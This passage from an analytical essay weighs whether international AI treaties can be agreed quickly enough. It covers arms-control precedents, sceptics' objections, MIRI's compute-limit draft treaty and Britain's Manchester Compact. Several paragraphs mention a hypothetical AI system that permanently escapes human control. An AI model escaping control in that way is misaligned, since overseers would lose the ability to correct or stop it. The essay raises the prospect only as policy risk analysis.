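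A slowdown in one country also loses its value once rivals catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A long slowdown therefore needs Chinese cooperation, which is what the treaty was supposed to secure. A temporary limit, like the interim accord with Iran, could slow development while the treaty is negotiated, but the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on it first.

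Expert opinion was cautious as President Xi Jinping prepared to visit Washington in September. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also told readers not to count them out. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. The visit produced a modest result. Amodei's November essay reports that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline doesn't limit what anyone builds, but governments have agreed on similarly light, narrow arrangements quickly before.

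### What a late treaty can still do

Arms control has usually come after the weapon. The NPT took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first nuclear explosions and after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Of the states that joined it without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has since tested one, after announcing that it was leaving. The CWC entered into force 82 years after the first large gas attack of the First World War, and its parties have since destroyed all the stocks they declared.

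An AI treaty that came too late for the first dangerous system could likewise limit who obtains that system and set rules for later, more capable ones. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect, because each new nuclear state needs its own fissile material, which is still scarce, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

Governments would therefore have to agree on a treaty against the spread of dangerous models before anyone published such a model. The first Chinese model to match GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index came out eight months later. If a rival matched the first dangerous model equally fast and published the weights, governments would have eight months from the first model's release to reach an agreement. That is long enough for something like the Chernobyl conventions, but too short for almost every treaty with inspections.

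The speed objection is strongest if the danger is an AI system that permanently escapes human control, because a treaty that comes afterwards is useless. But nobody knows when such a system will be possible. A treaty that takes eight years would come too late for a system built in 2030 but before one built in 2050. A government would have to be very confident in the earlier date to dismiss the treaty as too slow.

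Whether a late treaty does harm depends on its design. Bans defined by purpose cover later inventions, and the parties can revise a numerical limit without ratifying the treaty again. These methods keep the wording current, but they don't fully answer Leicht's objection, because a government that comes to see AI as the basis of its military power may reject the whole bargain. A narrow treaty is safer because it contains fewer trade-offs to reopen.

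### Whether quicker measures would do better

Legislation can be slow too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. That is slightly longer than the average multilateral agreement takes to reach signature, though most agreements then have to wait for ratification.

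Executive orders are much faster, but they reach only the companies that one government controls, and the next government can revoke them.

Governments can also make society more resilient to harm from AI instead of trying to restrain developers. Better defences work against AI from any country, and governments can build them without a rival's consent.

Britain has begun some of this work, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Its latest Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

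Resilience helps most with harms that people can survive and repair. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but no amount of preparation helps much against a permanent loss of control. Defences against a new pathogen fall in between, since vaccines and protective equipment save lives but take time to produce and distribute.

Most of the quicker measures would also make a treaty easier, because treaty inspectors would need chip registers, incident reports and outside evaluators inside companies. The argument for choosing these measures over a treaty works only if governments cannot do both. Britain did let one displace the other when it decided to put its own law second, but Parliament could pass a domestic law while diplomats negotiated.

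### Is speed the main obstacle?

Many sceptics would reject an AI treaty even if diplomats could finish it in a month. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for a treaty on AI and biological weapons are out of touch with reality because the main powers don't perceive the same threat. The leaders who negotiated after the Cuban missile crisis remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear one, but Lewis sees no equivalent today. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear.

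Lewis also suspects that China might enter talks to hold the United States back. In earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and excluded its own. China could use the same tactic with training compute, since a limit set just above the largest Chinese training run would restrain only American companies. Lewis would keep the talks out of the United Nations because each new participant makes agreement harder. The trade negotiations described earlier support this reasoning, but the arms control cases show little effect from the number of participants.

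Lewis wrote twelve days before the company leaders called for a slowdown. Those calls, and the hotline that followed, suggest some shared sense of danger can develop quickly. But a government can accept a hotline while believing it will win the race, so neither event shows that the United States or China would accept limits.

Leicht gives a different explanation, that no major power gains enough from a treaty the others could accept. The United States can change how American companies build AI through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. Other countries would hesitate to join a process led by China, for fear of losing access to American chips and models. Smaller powers have little leverage, and the leading countries may see their proposals as attempts to catch up. Checking compliance would expose secrets that the United States and China increasingly guard. Chatham House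 (2026), which published the report by Wilkinson and colleagues, likewise blames the failure of international governance so far on AI's current political economy rather than a lack of foresight.

Leicht's account of the United States is strongest for dangers that come from American companies. It is weaker for a dangerous model that a Chinese company might publish, because no American law can prevent that. Chinese law likewise cannot stop an American company from publishing one. Each government therefore has at least one thing to gain from the other, although neither may think it worth what it would have to give up in return.

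McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, object mainly that countries would cheat. They expect authoritarian governments to ignore an AI agreement while the United States obeys it and loses its lead, and they doubt that any country would give inspectors deep enough access to models and code. If they are right, a fast treaty would be worse than a slow one because it would constrain the United States sooner. They disagree with supporters of a treaty about verification, and a shorter negotiation would not settle that.

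#### Agreeing on a goal before the details

Some supporters of a treaty accept that political will matters most but are more hopeful. They argue that governments with a clear shared goal can start talks without knowing what the final rules will be. In the late 1940s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan to put all nuclear weapons under international control. Both countries still wanted to avoid nuclear war, despite many failed proposals, and they later dealt with the danger in parts, through separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals.

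The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement shows that negotiating without a common goal can produce a weak agreement. Governments decided in 2021 that they needed a binding instrument and adopted one in May 2025, which is a respectable speed. But they never settled what it was mainly for. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger health systems or safer supply chains. The final agreement left each country in charge of its own health policy and required little of anyone.

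Supporters think AI is closer to the nuclear case because the goal would be simple. Nobody would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until it was safe. But "safe" is open to interpretation, so a government that thinks its own developers can already manage the risk could endorse the goal and keep building. The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging about time, since more than two decades passed between the first plans for international control and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world avoided nuclear war during those decades partly by luck.

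Lack of will and lack of time are related, as Leicht's own argument shows. Fast progress keeps changing what governments think they could win or lose, which makes a stable bargain harder to reach. Still, supporters should prepare drafts and inspection equipment if the problem is time, whereas if it is will, they need evidence that persuades both governments, or checks that give away fewer secrets.

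### The case for starting now

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accept the speed objection's premise that AI may soon become dangerous, but conclude that governments should hurry. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

A council of the United States and China would run the agreement, and other countries would join over time. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much computing. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because these would let developers reach the same ability with less computing. People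 could keep using existing AI.

In their view, delay would make this treaty harder to enforce. AI chips may spread to more owners, more companies may learn to make them, and AI may begin to improve itself too quickly for inspectors to follow. The limit would also become less strict during the talks. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after four years could match one of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is about four times what DeepSeek-R1 used. The parties could set a lower limit then, but inspectors would have to watch many more small data centres.

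Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. Readers who think the risk is far lower, or that developers will solve the safety problem in time, have little reason to support the agreement, however quickly it could be reached.

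The argument for preparing early is easier to accept than the treaty itself. Finishing a draft and planning how to find chips would take little effort compared with the months they might save, and both would be useful for milder agreements too. Opening formal talks is a bigger step, since a government that joins only to stall can delay the others for years.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying a lighter and faster approach. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

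On 30 November Burnham named the proposal the Manchester Compact and set out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it.

The timetable is short. The Prime Minister's Office said that the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain wants agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, when the leaders' summit will be in Manchester, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Even if leaders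 agreed only at the end of 2027, the effort would have taken about fifteen months from Burnham's first announcement.

That is plausible for a political agreement on principles, since the Bletchley Declaration took five months. But at its current rate, METR's time horizon would grow about twelvefold between the November announcement and the end of 2027. Principles such as the ability to step in should still apply by then, but the technical standards may need revising before leaders have approved them.

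Political differences look like a bigger threat than lack of time. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on a *Politico* story, describes American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight schedule. Its title means "coalition of the willing", which suggests going ahead without the objectors, as Canada did on landmines. But *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Britain could get many signatures quickly without them, but the signatories would control few of the most advanced models.

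### Which treaties the objection hits hardest

The table sorts three kinds of agreement by how much damage a delay would do.

| Kind of agreement | What has to happen | If it arrives late | Force of the speed objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, verified limit on AI development | The US and China accept inspections, then negotiate detailed rules | It cannot reverse a loss of control or recall published weights | Strong |
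| Ban on one use of AI | The main military powers agree to give up that use | It still prevents later uses | Moderate |
| Added measure under an existing weapons treaty | The parties agree at one of their conferences | The existing ban applies in the meantime | Weak for the ban, stronger for inspections |

The speed objection is strongest against a verified limit on development, which must take effect before anyone builds the system it is meant to prevent. By Guest's figures, the United States and China have only about a 10 percent chance of signing such an agreement within three years, even if both governments became alarmed today. For anyone who expects an uncontrollable system by 2030, the objection is decisive against relying on this treaty alone, but not against negotiating it alongside a temporary limit and national rules, which could slow development during the talks.

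A ban on a particular use of AI could, for example, forbid systems to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. New models would not make this rule obsolete. A government could obey it on the day it signed, without waiting for new monitoring hardware, but other governments would find it hard to check compliance. Delay also makes a ban harder to agree on, because armed forces become attached to weapons they have bought and trained with. That may be one reason the talks on autonomous weapons have become no easier after thirteen years, although the basic proposal is hardly out of date.

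Adding to an existing treaty avoids much of the delay. Lewis has doubts about a new agreement, but he considers what the BWC and similar treaties might need to deal with AI. Making a biological weapon with AI's help is already illegal, so the most useful additions would help governments notice new dangers and respond to them. One example is the scientific advisory body that delegates have been discussing in Geneva. Creating it would not require every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

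The weak point is the conference calendar. A measure that misses the Biological Weapons Convention's 2027 review conference may have to wait until 2032, unless the parties let their annual meeting adopt it.
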